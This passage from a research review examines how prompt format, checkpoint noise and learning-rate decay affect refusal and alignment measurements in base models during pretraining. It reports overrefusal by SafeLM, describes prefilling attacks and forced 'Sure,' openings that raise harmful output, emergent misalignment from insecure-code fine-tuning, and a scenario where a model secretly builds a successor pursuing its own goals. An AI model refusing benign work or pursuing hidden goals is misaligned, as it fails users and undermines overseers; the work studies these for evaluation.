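Sclar and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because they tested base models with small format changes and at least one example. Their spreads were larger when the start of the model's response had to match the correct answer than when they compared probabilities. Rigid matching therefore seems to make base models look more sensitive too, but it isn't the only cause. Hua and colleagues could object that comparing probabilities is also unreliable. The POSIX results partly answer that objection. The probabilities of a base model's own responses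 change with the prompt, although a response can become less probable and still be the one the model gives.

To settle the matter, a researcher would need to have a base model answer the same questions in several formats, all with exemplars, and score each response with both a matching program and a judge. None of these studies did this.

The scoring method could make a model's refusal rate appear to change between checkpoints when it hasn't. Suppose a base model refuses 40% of harmful requests at two checkpoints, and a program counts only responses that contain "I can't" or "I'm sorry". If 60% of the early refusals and 90% of the late ones contain either phrase, the measured refusal rate rises from 24% to 36%. A judge could avoid this error, but Messing found that the wording of its instructions can make it stricter or more lenient.

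### Wording in alignment tests

Most of this evidence comes from tests of knowledge and classification. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small group of researchers tested whether wording also affects alignment evaluations, using 14 assistant models and no base models. The evaluations covered honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers rewrote each prompt in 26 ways, with changes such as typos, formatting, tone and framing, and used language models to judge the responses.

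The results were mostly inconsistent. More capable models weren't generally less sensitive, and changes in tone or framing didn't generally have larger effects than changes in formatting. The design made small effects hard to detect. The honesty and persuasion tests each had only two original prompts, and each model answered every rewritten prompt four times, so each test gave eight yes-or-no judgements per model for each kind of rewriting. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points.

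The sycophancy test gave clearer results. For almost all the models, rewriting the prompt changed the score more than repeating the original prompt did. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though the link with capability depended largely on a few weaker Llama assistants. If less capable base models respond the same way, a hypothetical framing would affect early checkpoints more than late ones and could make alignment appear to improve during training.

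## Noise in the test or change in the model

When a score drops at one checkpoint and recovers at the next, the test may be noisy, or the model may have behaved differently at that point in training. A developer who sees refusals fall should ignore the drop if it is noise and investigate it if the model changed.

### How much scores move between checkpoints

Scores often go up and down during pretraining. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested seven base models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, using prompts with four exemplars. The largest model improved in the long run, but its scores kept fluctuating in every task category except machine translation. Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for its multiple-choice score and 0.6 points for its average over all tasks. The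 answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong well after early training, and larger models weren't consistently more stable than smaller ones.

Fluctuations of this size can reverse a conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from a first round of training on synthetic data. In one comparison, the model with this training scored 2.93 points higher at a single checkpoint but 0.28 points lower on average over six checkpoints, and it scored higher at only two of the six.

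Small tests add to the problem. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tested 54 base checkpoints, and three of its benchmarks had only 50 questions each, so one question moved the score by two points. The paper used the same settings throughout and concluded that the curves show changes in the model itself.

With a fixed prompt and no sampling noise, any difference in score between two checkpoints must come from their weights. But the new weights may only have changed how the model responds to that particular prompt, which is the prompt-by-checkpoint interaction in the variance model.

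A change in the weights can also be real without meaning much. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models of that size, varying only the starting weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks on which these models' scores differed a lot also tended to fluctuate a lot between checkpoints. Some of the short-term movement in scores is therefore probably as arbitrary as the choice of random seed.

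### A prompt designed for base models

In *BOSE*, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) attribute the erratic scores of early checkpoints mainly to the test. They argue that these checkpoints can't answer questions in the way the prompt requires. To check this, they compared two ways of testing 96 checkpoints from their own training runs of 1- and 2-billion-parameter models.

For open-ended questions, the baseline was a prompt written for assistants. It states that the model is an expert, instructs it to reason step by step and give a final answer in a set format, and contains no exemplars. The BOSE prompt replaces these instructions with several solved problems, each laid out as "Problem:" and "Solution:". The software stops the model if it writes "Problem:" again, because a base model would often invent another question.

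For multiple-choice questions, the baseline uses the lettered form and BOSE uses the cloze form, which also gave Gu and colleagues a usable signal earlier in training.

Luan and colleagues measured stability with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It compares every pair of checkpoints and counts the pairs in which the later checkpoint has the higher score. With n checkpoints and P such pairs,

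τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

With n checkpoints, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. τ is 1 if the score rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and 0 if half the pairs are in order. For example, four checkpoints with scores of 10, 30, 20 and 40 make six pairs, of which five are in order, so τ is 0.67.

The table shows τ for three of the nine benchmarks and the averages.

| Benchmark | 1B, baseline | 1B, BOSE | 2B, baseline | 2B, BOSE |
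|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMath (open-ended) | 0.418 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.736 |
| Minerva Math (open-ended) | 0.264 | 0.089 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice) | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.603 | 0.874 |
| Average of six open-ended benchmarks | 0.340 | 0.409 | 0.459 | 0.539 |
| Average of three multiple-choice benchmarks | 0.591 | 0.839 | 0.780 | 0.867 |
| Average of all nine | 0.423 | 0.552 | 0.566 | 0.648 |

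Overall, the share of pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher rose from about 71% to 78% for the smaller model and from 78% to 82% for the larger one. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from the three multiple-choice benchmarks. On the open-ended ones, which are more like a test of written refusals, τ rose by only 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Four of the 18 results got worse, including both for Minerva Math. Luan and colleagues suggest that some benchmarks were too hard for such small models.

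The BOSE prompt differs from the baseline in both its wording and its use of exemplars, so these results don't show which of the two made the scores steadier. A test of accuracy did vary them separately, and it showed that how much exemplars help depends heavily on the wording around them. With the baseline wording, adding exemplars raised the average accuracy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B from 4.5% to 12.1%. With the BOSE wording, adding them raised it from 15.8% to 36.9%.

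They also checked whether BOSE only made answers easier for a program to recognise. When GPT-4o judged the same model's answers to CMath, a set of school mathematics problems, it marked 22.7% correct with the baseline prompt and 53.9% with BOSE, nearly the same figures as the usual program had given. The program had missed many correct answers on a harder set of college mathematics problems, but BOSE still beat the baseline there when GPT-4o judged, by 24.4% to 9.9%. The prompt had therefore changed how well the model solved problems.

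### What a steadily rising score leaves out

Kendall's τ is highest when scores rise at every checkpoint. That is reasonable for arithmetic, which a model should get better at with more training, but a safety behaviour might rise and then fall. Suppose a model's true refusal rates at seven checkpoints are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 35%, 25% and 15%. A perfectly accurate test would have a τ of only 0.14. A test that missed the decline could have a much higher τ, so a developer who chose prompts by their τ would tend to reject those that revealed the decline.

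τ can also be high when a test measures the wrong thing. For example, an attack success rate can rise smoothly only because the model is learning to write.

Nishida and colleagues use a measure that doesn't favour growth, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

(|L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |Lₘ − Lₘ₋₁|) / (m − 1)

Here L₁ to Lₘ are the scores at m checkpoints. In the refusal example, the measure gives 9.2 points. All of that change is real, but the measure would give the same result if it were all noise. Distinguishing real change from noise requires evidence beyond a single curve, such as a second prompt or a repeated test.

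In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two sources by reducing each in turn. They steadied the model by averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints, and the test by sampling 16 answers to each question and estimating how often at least one would be correct. On mathematics and coding benchmarks, their largest model's average τ was 0.652 with neither change, 0.733 with averaged weights, 0.722 with repeated sampling and 0.808 with both, so both sources seem to have contributed. However, this result also relies on τ, and counting any success in 16 attempts changes what the test measures. On harmful requests, for example, it would treat a model that complies once in 16 attempts the same as one that usually complies.

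Luan and colleagues used another check that doesn't assume growth. They gave a series of base models the same instruction training and tested whether the base models' scores predicted the ranking of the resulting assistants. Across 16 of their own checkpoints, the average rank correlation was 0.073 with the baseline prompt and 0.261 with the BOSE prompt. For six Llama models of very different sizes, compared with their official assistants, the correlation rose from 0.412 to 0.778 with the BOSE prompt. Even with the better prompt, base-model scores only weakly predicted which checkpoint of a single run would make the best assistant.

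### A fall from 81% to 0%

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that a jagged curve can reflect a change in the model. In its few-shot tests, the exemplars fit two different rules, and the model's answer to the test question shows which rule it is using.

In one test, the prompt contains 32 simple sums whose answers run in order from 1 to 32. The next question might be 68 − 62, which a model answers with 6 if it does the subtraction or 33 if it continues the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so the standard error of a score of 81% is less than 2 points.

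The researchers found similar swings in other tests. In one, the exemplars label positive reviews as negative and vice versa, and the model has to do the same. In another, the prompt gives about 90 ordinary facts about a historical figure without naming them. When the figure was Hitler, the model identified him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. But on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The Apertus models, another open family, also showed swings.

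Smaller models sometimes had steadier curves because they never used the right rule, so a steady curve is not in itself a good result. For example, in a letter-counting test where all the exemplars had the same answer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored near 0% throughout pretraining.

Swings like these are easy to miss. Someone who tested the larger model only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have seen almost no change. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) finds that the ability to learn from exemplars grows gradually on complex tasks but seems to appear suddenly on easy pattern-based ones. It suggests that the growth on easy tasks may look sudden because the available checkpoints are too far apart.

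### What the controls rule out

Wen and colleagues considered several ways the test could have produced the swings. A generally noisy method or a damaged checkpoint at 2.19 trillion tokens should have affected ordinary tasks too, but scores on ten common datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, stayed stable throughout pretraining.

Most of the tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so badly formatted responses didn't cause the swings. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, which rules out tiny changes in probability that tipped many questions from one answer to the other.

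The particular wording doesn't seem to explain the swings either. The researchers had Claude write two paraphrased versions of two film-review datasets. When they reversed the labels and tested the same checkpoints on the original and paraphrased versions, the scores rose and fell together. They also drew the exemplars with four random seeds at every checkpoint and averaged the results.

The evidence on training itself is less complete. When the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step, the probabilities barely changed, even with a very large step. This shows that the checkpoint wasn't so unstable that any update would change its answers. But neighbouring checkpoints in the example are 20 billion tokens apart, far more than one step, so ordinary drift could still play a part. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

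A checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another. Across checkpoints, scores on the two film-review datasets correlated at only 0.43. In an earlier version of the study, Wen and colleagues reported a correlation below 0.1 between sentiment and topic classification. They suggest that datasets differ in how strongly their texts push the model toward the wrong rule. Larger models were more consistent across datasets. If the same is true of refusals, a fall in refusals of one kind of request may not extend to others, and a test with only one kind could make a local change look general.

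Even a small disturbance in training can have lasting effects. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same slight change to two checkpoints of a small model and continued training. After 1,000 steps, the more stable checkpoint still produced identical text for 75% of prompts, and 99% of its benchmark answers were unchanged. For the more sensitive checkpoint, the figures were 0% and 87%. Written responses can evidently change much more than multiple-choice answers, so tests that judge written refusals may need more repetition than tests that compare fixed answers.

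### Whether the swings are exemplar sensitivity

One could read these swings as an extreme case of exemplar sensitivity that varies between checkpoints. The model's stable results on ordinary mathematics problems suggest that it could still do sums at 2.19 trillion tokens, but its response to 32 exemplars with answers in sequence had changed. If the answers had been in random order, it would have had no sequence to continue, and its score might have stayed high. On this reading, the swings are weak evidence about its arithmetic ability.

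*From Copying to Composition* (2026) offers some independent support for this. It uses a task that distinguishes between copying a value from the prompt and combining parts of the prompt into a new answer. It finds that in-context learning develops as different cues in the prompt come to determine the model's answer, and that the abilities involved develop at different times. The same prompt could therefore draw on different abilities at different checkpoints. However, the study uses a single artificial task and describes how abilities develop over training, not sudden losses and recoveries.

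Exemplar sensitivity in the usual sense can't be the whole explanation. A different random draw of exemplars keeps the misleading pattern, and so does a paraphrase. The model was responding to something all these prompts had in common. Accuracy also swung between checkpoints in some tests without exemplars. Wen and colleagues found this when they gave the 32-billion-parameter model 200 versions of a question about a bat and a ball, along with similar puzzles. The bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

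Fine-tuning gave unstable results too. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Of the many checkpoints given the same insecure-code training, some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others became slightly safer.

They then picked two checkpoints of the larger Olmo 3 model, one that did well across their tests (4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (4.9 trillion). They trained both as general assistants on the same 50,000 examples, 1,000 of which were safety examples, and tested them with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The model trained from the earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness, and the one from the later checkpoint scored 21%. If the differences between checkpoints existed only in few-shot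 prompts, there would be little reason to expect this gap. But the two checkpoints were chosen for their extreme results, so the comparison doesn't show how well few-shot scores predict safety in general.

Wen and colleagues propose that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses. To test this, they continued training one checkpoint on data from parts of the original run that had pushed the model towards one rule or the other. With each selection, results on the sequence test became steadier and favoured the expected rule, while randomly chosen data left large swings. The experiment was small and used a single task, but it suggests that the data can cause the swings.

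The two readings are partly compatible, because a change in the weights can make the model use a different rule that only certain prompts reveal. This matters for refusal probes because their exemplars can also fit two rules. Suppose a prompt alternates between answered questions and refusals, and the harmful test request comes where the pattern calls for an answer. One checkpoint might refuse because the request is harmful, while the next might answer because it is following the alternation, and a developer would see refusals collapse. Averaging over eight prompts wouldn't help if they all alternated and so shared the same error; they would have to place the refusals differently.

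None of Wen and colleagues' few-shot tests measures refusals, and they chose tempting patterns on purpose. Results on their ordinary tasks were stable, so few-shot results don't always vary this much. A refusal probe could resemble either kind of test, depending on its exemplars.

### Whether prompt sensitivity falls during pretraining

An older study, *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), looked directly at how the effect of prompt format changes with training. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early open model, on individual tasks. They then tested the fine-tuned models with four exemplars in three formats: the one used in fine-tuning, a readable instruction, and the bare input and output.

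At early checkpoints, using the same format for the test as for the fine-tuning was crucial. At later checkpoints, the models did about as well with the instruction format. The bare format gave the worst results. Sun and Dredze concluded that fine-tuned models are very sensitive to the prompt, but that more pretraining reduces this sensitivity.

If the same is true of base models without fine-tuning, an unfamiliar format would lower early scores more than late ones and make progress look faster than it is. But the study doesn't show this, since fine-tuning itself may have created the preference for one format. It also followed only one small model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that larger models are less sensitive to prompts, which is consistent with such a decline, but it compared finished models.

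The Olmo 3 results show that any such decline isn't uniform. After more than 2 trillion tokens, the larger model could still switch back and forth between ignoring a misleading pattern and following it. A model might become steadily less sensitive to format while its sensitivity to patterns in the answers rises and falls.

Sun and Dredze also found that the base model learned something useful during pretraining that its few-shot scores didn't show. On some tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its four-exemplar score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning. A flat refusal curve could likewise hide a change that assistant training would bring out.

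### The effect of the learning rate

Changes in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also affect scores at every checkpoint. In many recent runs, the rate stays high for most of pretraining and then falls towards the end, a stage called decay. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that benchmark scores were noisy from step to step while the rate was constant. The checkpoints benefited from the lower rate in the final decay stage, which covered 5 trillion tokens.

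The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much learning-rate decay can affect scores. While training an 8-billion-parameter model, the developers created three side branches, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and lowered the learning rate in each. Scores rose quickly in every branch once decay began. In a later stage of training, they again rose sharply when decay began after about 10 trillion tokens, especially on reasoning and mathematics.

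A sudden rise in refusals near the end of training could therefore have several causes. If a developer lowers the learning rate and adds instruction data at the same time, the curve can't show which change caused the rise. Learning rate decay can't explain the Olmo 3 swing in the same way, because the score fell and recovered within 40 billion tokens, long before the end of the run.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared intermediate checkpoints with models whose training was planned to end at the same point. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a full learning-rate schedule, and saved checkpoints at the same two points in a 160-billion-token run. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks before fine-tuning. The mathematics columns show the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers was right,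 after each model received the same short fine-tuning.

| Model | Multiple choice | Easiest mathematics problems | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion tokens | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| Full run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

On multiple choice, the checkpoints scored about a third of a point below the full runs at both 20 and 40 billion tokens. Both kinds of model improved by about 3 points between those lengths, so the gap barely affects the comparison. On mathematics, the gap grew because the full runs scored about the same at both lengths, while the checkpoints fell by 2 points on the easiest problems and 4 on the next level. A researcher who looked only at the checkpoints would have concluded that more training made the model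 worse at mathematics. With one run of each kind, some of the difference between the checkpoints and the full runs may be chance.

The missing decay also affects some models more than others. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate improves a model's predictions more when the model is larger, the earlier learning rate was higher or each training step used less data. Adjusting every score by the same amount therefore wouldn't correct for the missing decay.

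How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. To find out whether a model's behaviour is changing during a run, the developer should compare checkpoints from a period with a constant learning rate. To find out how safe the model would be if training ended now, the developer needs a branch with its own learning-rate decay, like those of LLM-jp-4. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints takes less compute and has a similar effect, but *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) finds that it can't fully replace decay.

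## What a refusal from a base model shows

A refusal rate can be the same with every prompt and still be a poor measure of how readily a model refuses. A base model gives a harmful answer only if it responds to the prompt as a request and then doesn't refuse. How often it responds to prompts as requests and how often it then refuses can both change during pretraining, and a single score doesn't separate the two.

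### Following and refusing

Let f be the share of harmful prompts that the model responds to as requests, instead of continuing them as some other kind of text. Let r be the share of those requests that it refuses. Then

Refusals = f × r

Harmful compliance = f × (1 − r)

The remaining prompts, a share of 1 − f, get neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The attack success rate measures harmful compliance. The table applies the formulas to two invented checkpoints.

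| Result | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts treated as requests (f) | 30% | 90% |
| Share of those requests refused (r) | 10% | 50% |
| Refusals, as a share of all prompts | 3% | 45% |
| Harmful compliance, as a share of all prompts | 27% | 45% |
| Neither | 70% | 10% |

Harmful compliance rises from 27% at the early checkpoint to 45% at the late one, even though r, the chance that the model refuses a request it is able to follow, rises from 10% to 50%. If r had stayed at 10%, harmful compliance would have reached 81%. At the late checkpoint, r would have to exceed 70% to bring harmful compliance below its early level.

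The late checkpoint is less safe in the sense that it produces more harmful answers, which matters if someone might misuse it. For a developer checking whether the safety data is working, the relevant measure is r, which has improved.

The share of refusals among all prompts can mislead in the other direction. If r were 50% at both checkpoints, that share would rise from 15% to 45% only because the model had learned to follow requests.

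If every followed request ends in either refusal or harmful compliance, r is the number of refusals divided by the total of the two. This estimate is less certain for early checkpoints. The early checkpoint in the table follows only 60 of the 200 requests, and these may be the most plainly worded ones. Comparing the two checkpoints only on requests that both followed would remove any such difference in wording but leave even fewer requests.

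### Refusals without exemplars

In 2024, many researchers thought that models learned to refuse only during assistant training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". In its comparison of base models with assistants, the base models' prompts had nothing before the instruction.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found otherwise when they added labels for a user and an assistant. They gave 100 harmful instructions, without exemplars, to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding assistants refused 90% and 3%.

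The prompt format differed between the models. The Qwen 1.5 base model worked with the chat template of its assistant version, the fixed text that marks where the user's message and the response begin. The Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma 2's own template, so the researchers changed the label before the response from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA 1, they used the format of Vicuna, an assistant built on it, but removed the opening description of a helpful assistant so that this description wouldn't influence the result.

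If Kissane and colleagues had kept Gemma's original template, they might have found few refusals because the model rarely followed instructions. The same could happen with an early checkpoint. If the template is fixed and the model learns it partway through pretraining, refusals would become more frequent even if r stayed the same.

The description of the assistant in Vicuna's prompt, which Kissane and colleagues removed, can have a large effect on refusals. A comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when Vicuna's description was added. The description promises "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and doesn't mention harm or refusals. Many of the refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help.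 A model that replied this way to every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%.

Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on their exact refusal rates because the rates are sensitive to the prompt. Their phrase list would also have missed refusals with unusual openings.

### Refusals in Olmo 3

More recently, Wang and colleagues, who showed that "Okay" can make a base model reason, also tested refusals in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, whose training data is public. They used *XSTest* (2023), a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The prompts had "User" and "Assistant" labels but no exemplars. The model answered each prompt eight times, and a separate model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

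The table shows the results for the base model on its own and with different openings forced on its responses.

| Forced opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay" after a full stop and two line breaks | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

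Without a forced opening, refusals and harmful responses together made up about 84% of the responses to unsafe prompts. The other 16% or so were neither, so counting every non-refusal as compliance would overstate the harm. With "Okay" after the line breaks, about 18% of responses weren't refusals, but almost none were harmful. The harmful label is also an inexact measure of compliance, because it covers responses that only start to comply or that repeat the request.

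The same weights refuse between 18% and 99% of unsafe prompts, depending on the opening. A base model's ordinary refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how often it chooses each opening:

Refusal rate = sum over openings c of P(c) × P(refusal | c)

Suppose a model begins 40% of its responses with "I'm sorry" and 60% with "Sure,", and refuses after each opening at the rate in the table. Its overall refusal rate is about 50%. If a later checkpoint reverses those shares, the overall rate rises to about 67%, although the refusal rate after each opening stays the same. The model has changed, but a refusal exemplar could hide the change by making "I'm sorry" likely at both checkpoints.

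Openings also work differently in different models. In two Qwen3 base models, "Okay" after a paragraph break made refusals of unsafe prompts less common.

### Where a base model could learn to refuse

A developer can learn more from a refusal if they know its source. If a base model refuses because its training data contains many refusals by AI assistants, its refusals may depend on whether the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. Refusals from base models have four main explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model.

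| Possible source of refusals | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Conversations with AI assistants on web pages | Models trained on text from before ChatGPT rarely refuse, and later web text makes refusals more common |
| Instruction data that developers add to pretraining | Refusals increase when this data enters training |
| Filters that remove harmful text | Stronger filtering leads to more refusals, even if no one adds refusals to the data |
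| Refusals between people in ordinary text | Models refuse without any assistant text, and the rate depends on who seems to be speaking |

Text written by AI assistants has probably become more common on the web. Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in the web crawls used to build its FineWeb dataset. Their frequency was roughly constant until an early 2023 crawl, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. People also use some of these phrases, and the count doesn't show how many came from refusals.

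Assistant text can't be the only source of these refusals. LLaMA 1's web data all dates from before November 2022, yet Kissane and colleagues found that the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia, whose training data is older still, refused 13%. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, but many of those from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 resembled an assistant's. Assistant text may therefore have affected how newer models word their refusals more than whether they refuse. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so some of the difference may be due to ability.

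Developers sometimes deliberately add assistant-style text to pretraining data. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was pretrained partly on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 was too, that could explain why it worked with a chat template.

The OLMo models allow a better check because their data is public. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 1.1% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix comes from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset made for training assistants, and 5% from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. The mix has 100 billion tokens, so the Tulu 3 SFT portion alone is over a billion tokens. OLMo 2's midtraining data also included Flan, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

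*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, but refused nearly all of them after assistant training. The base model's refusal rate was lower than Olmo 3's 56.3%, which suggests that task instructions alone don't produce many refusals and that assistant data might. But the Olmo 3 model is seven times as large, and the two studies used different harmful prompts. The smaller model may also have refused little because it rarely followed requests.

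Wang and colleagues found a more direct link to the training data. They collected 1,800 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining sources in which a paragraph began with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they forced the model to begin with "I'm sorry", its internal activations became more similar to the ones these documents produce. This shows that the data contains text worded as refusals and that the model processes its own refusals similarly. It doesn't show that the documents caused the refusals, or whether people or AI systems wrote the documents.

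Testing the same prompts on Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after midtraining would show whether refusals increase at that stage. Finding out whether the assistant data is responsible would require removing it and repeating midtraining. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment for reasoning, but not for refusals.

Removing refusals from midtraining data could make them rare without removing the model's ability to refuse. Their reasoning result suggests this. After they replaced every "okay" in the midtraining data, the probability of the model producing "Okay" after a full stop and two line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when they forced the model to begin with "Okay", it still reasoned, perhaps because the association between "Okay" and reasoning had formed before midtraining.

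Filtering harmful text out of pretraining data can make a base model more likely to refuse, even if no refusals are added. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful requests, 90 followed by an answer and 10 by a refusal. If a filter removes 80 of the answered requests, the share followed by a refusal rises from 10% to 50%. Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining data to remove unsafe text.

One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* proposed filtering as the main explanation, but withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1's refusals. Sam and colleagues' experiment on the timing of safety data also suggests that filtering has limits, because training only on safe text produced their least safe base model. But that experiment tested safety more broadly than a refusal rate does. A direct test would train two models on the same data, with and without a filter, and compare r.

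Base models may learn to refuse from ordinary human text. People refuse harmful requests too, and they often write that they can't help because they don't know how. This would fit the incompetent refusals from Pythia and the blunt ones from LLaMA 1. However, a commenter who searched Pythia's training data for one of its refusals found no examples, and thought a person was unlikely to have written it. Pythia may have combined more common phrases.

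*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It trained base models on stories with human characters, then used a few-shot prompt to set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The assistant picked up behaviours mainly from the helpful characters. When the prompt set up a sarcastic persona instead, the model picked up more from the sarcastic and dismissive characters. A base model can therefore apply what it learns about people to an assistant in a prompt, but these results don't show that it learns refusals this way.

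Changing the label before the response would be a simple way to test whether refusals come from ordinary text. If they do, a base model should refuse less often as a "Henchman" than as an "Assistant", as one commenter suggested. The result would be clearest in a model trained on no text about or from AI assistants, since a newer model could also have learned from such text what the word "Assistant" implies.

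*Introducing talkie* presents such a model, a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. talkie-lm's model collection *talkie 13b* also includes a modern version with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation. If the pre-1931 model refuses harmful requests, it can't have learned to do so from AI assistants. "User" and "Assistant" labels might be unfamiliar to it, so the test should also use a format from its own period, such as a letter and a reply. Otherwise, a low refusal rate could again mean only that the model didn't follow the request.

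### What to report with a refusal rate

A refusal rate should be reported with the share of harmless instructions that the model follows under the same few-shot prompt. Suppose two checkpoints each refuse 12% of harmful requests, but the first follows 30% of harmless instructions and the second 90%. If each checkpoint treats harmful prompts as requests as often as it follows harmless instructions, the first refuses about 40% of the harmful prompts it treats as requests, and the second about 13%. Harmless instructions are used for this estimate because it is easier to tell whether the model has followed them. When a model gives a vague response to a harmful request, a judge may not be able to tell whether it is avoiding the request or failing to understand it.

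The harmless instructions should be similar to the harmful ones in length and form. If the harmless ones are much easier, the model will seem to follow more of the harmful requests than it does, and the estimate of r will be too low. Some should also be worded like harmful requests, as the safe prompts in *XSTest* are, to reveal refusals that have nothing to do with harm. *Beyond Safe Data* gives examples from SafeLM, a model with refusals in its pretraining data. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and to design an advertisement for diapers.

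The rate of incoherent output matters too, because a test that counts only harmful answers treats nonsense as safe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this when testing fine-tuned assistants by using a judge to label each response as a refusal, compliance or incoherent text. For base models, the judge also needs a label for coherent text that doesn't respond to the request, such as a list of further instructions. Otherwise, that text would get one of the other three labels, and which one it gets could vary between checkpoints.

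## Safety behaviour measured during pretraining

Four recent studies measured safety in base models without using a few-shot probe. Tice and colleagues had models choose between two actions, while the other three studies had them finish harmful texts. Only Tice and colleagues followed a series of checkpoints, and no study varied exemplars, order and wording from one checkpoint to the next. The results still give some idea of how large real changes in safety behaviour are compared with the effect of the prompt.

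### Choosing between two actions

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model acts when the prompt describes it as an AI. They compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with about 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining:

- an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary data
- a filtered model, whose data contained almost no text about AI
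- a model with added misalignment text, where about 1% of the data was synthetic documents about AI systems that choose misaligned actions
- a model with added alignment text, where the same share described AI systems that choose aligned actions

The test has 4,174 scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly pursue the model's own. The prompt lists two actions, one aligned and one misaligned, as options A and B, and ends where the answer letter should come.

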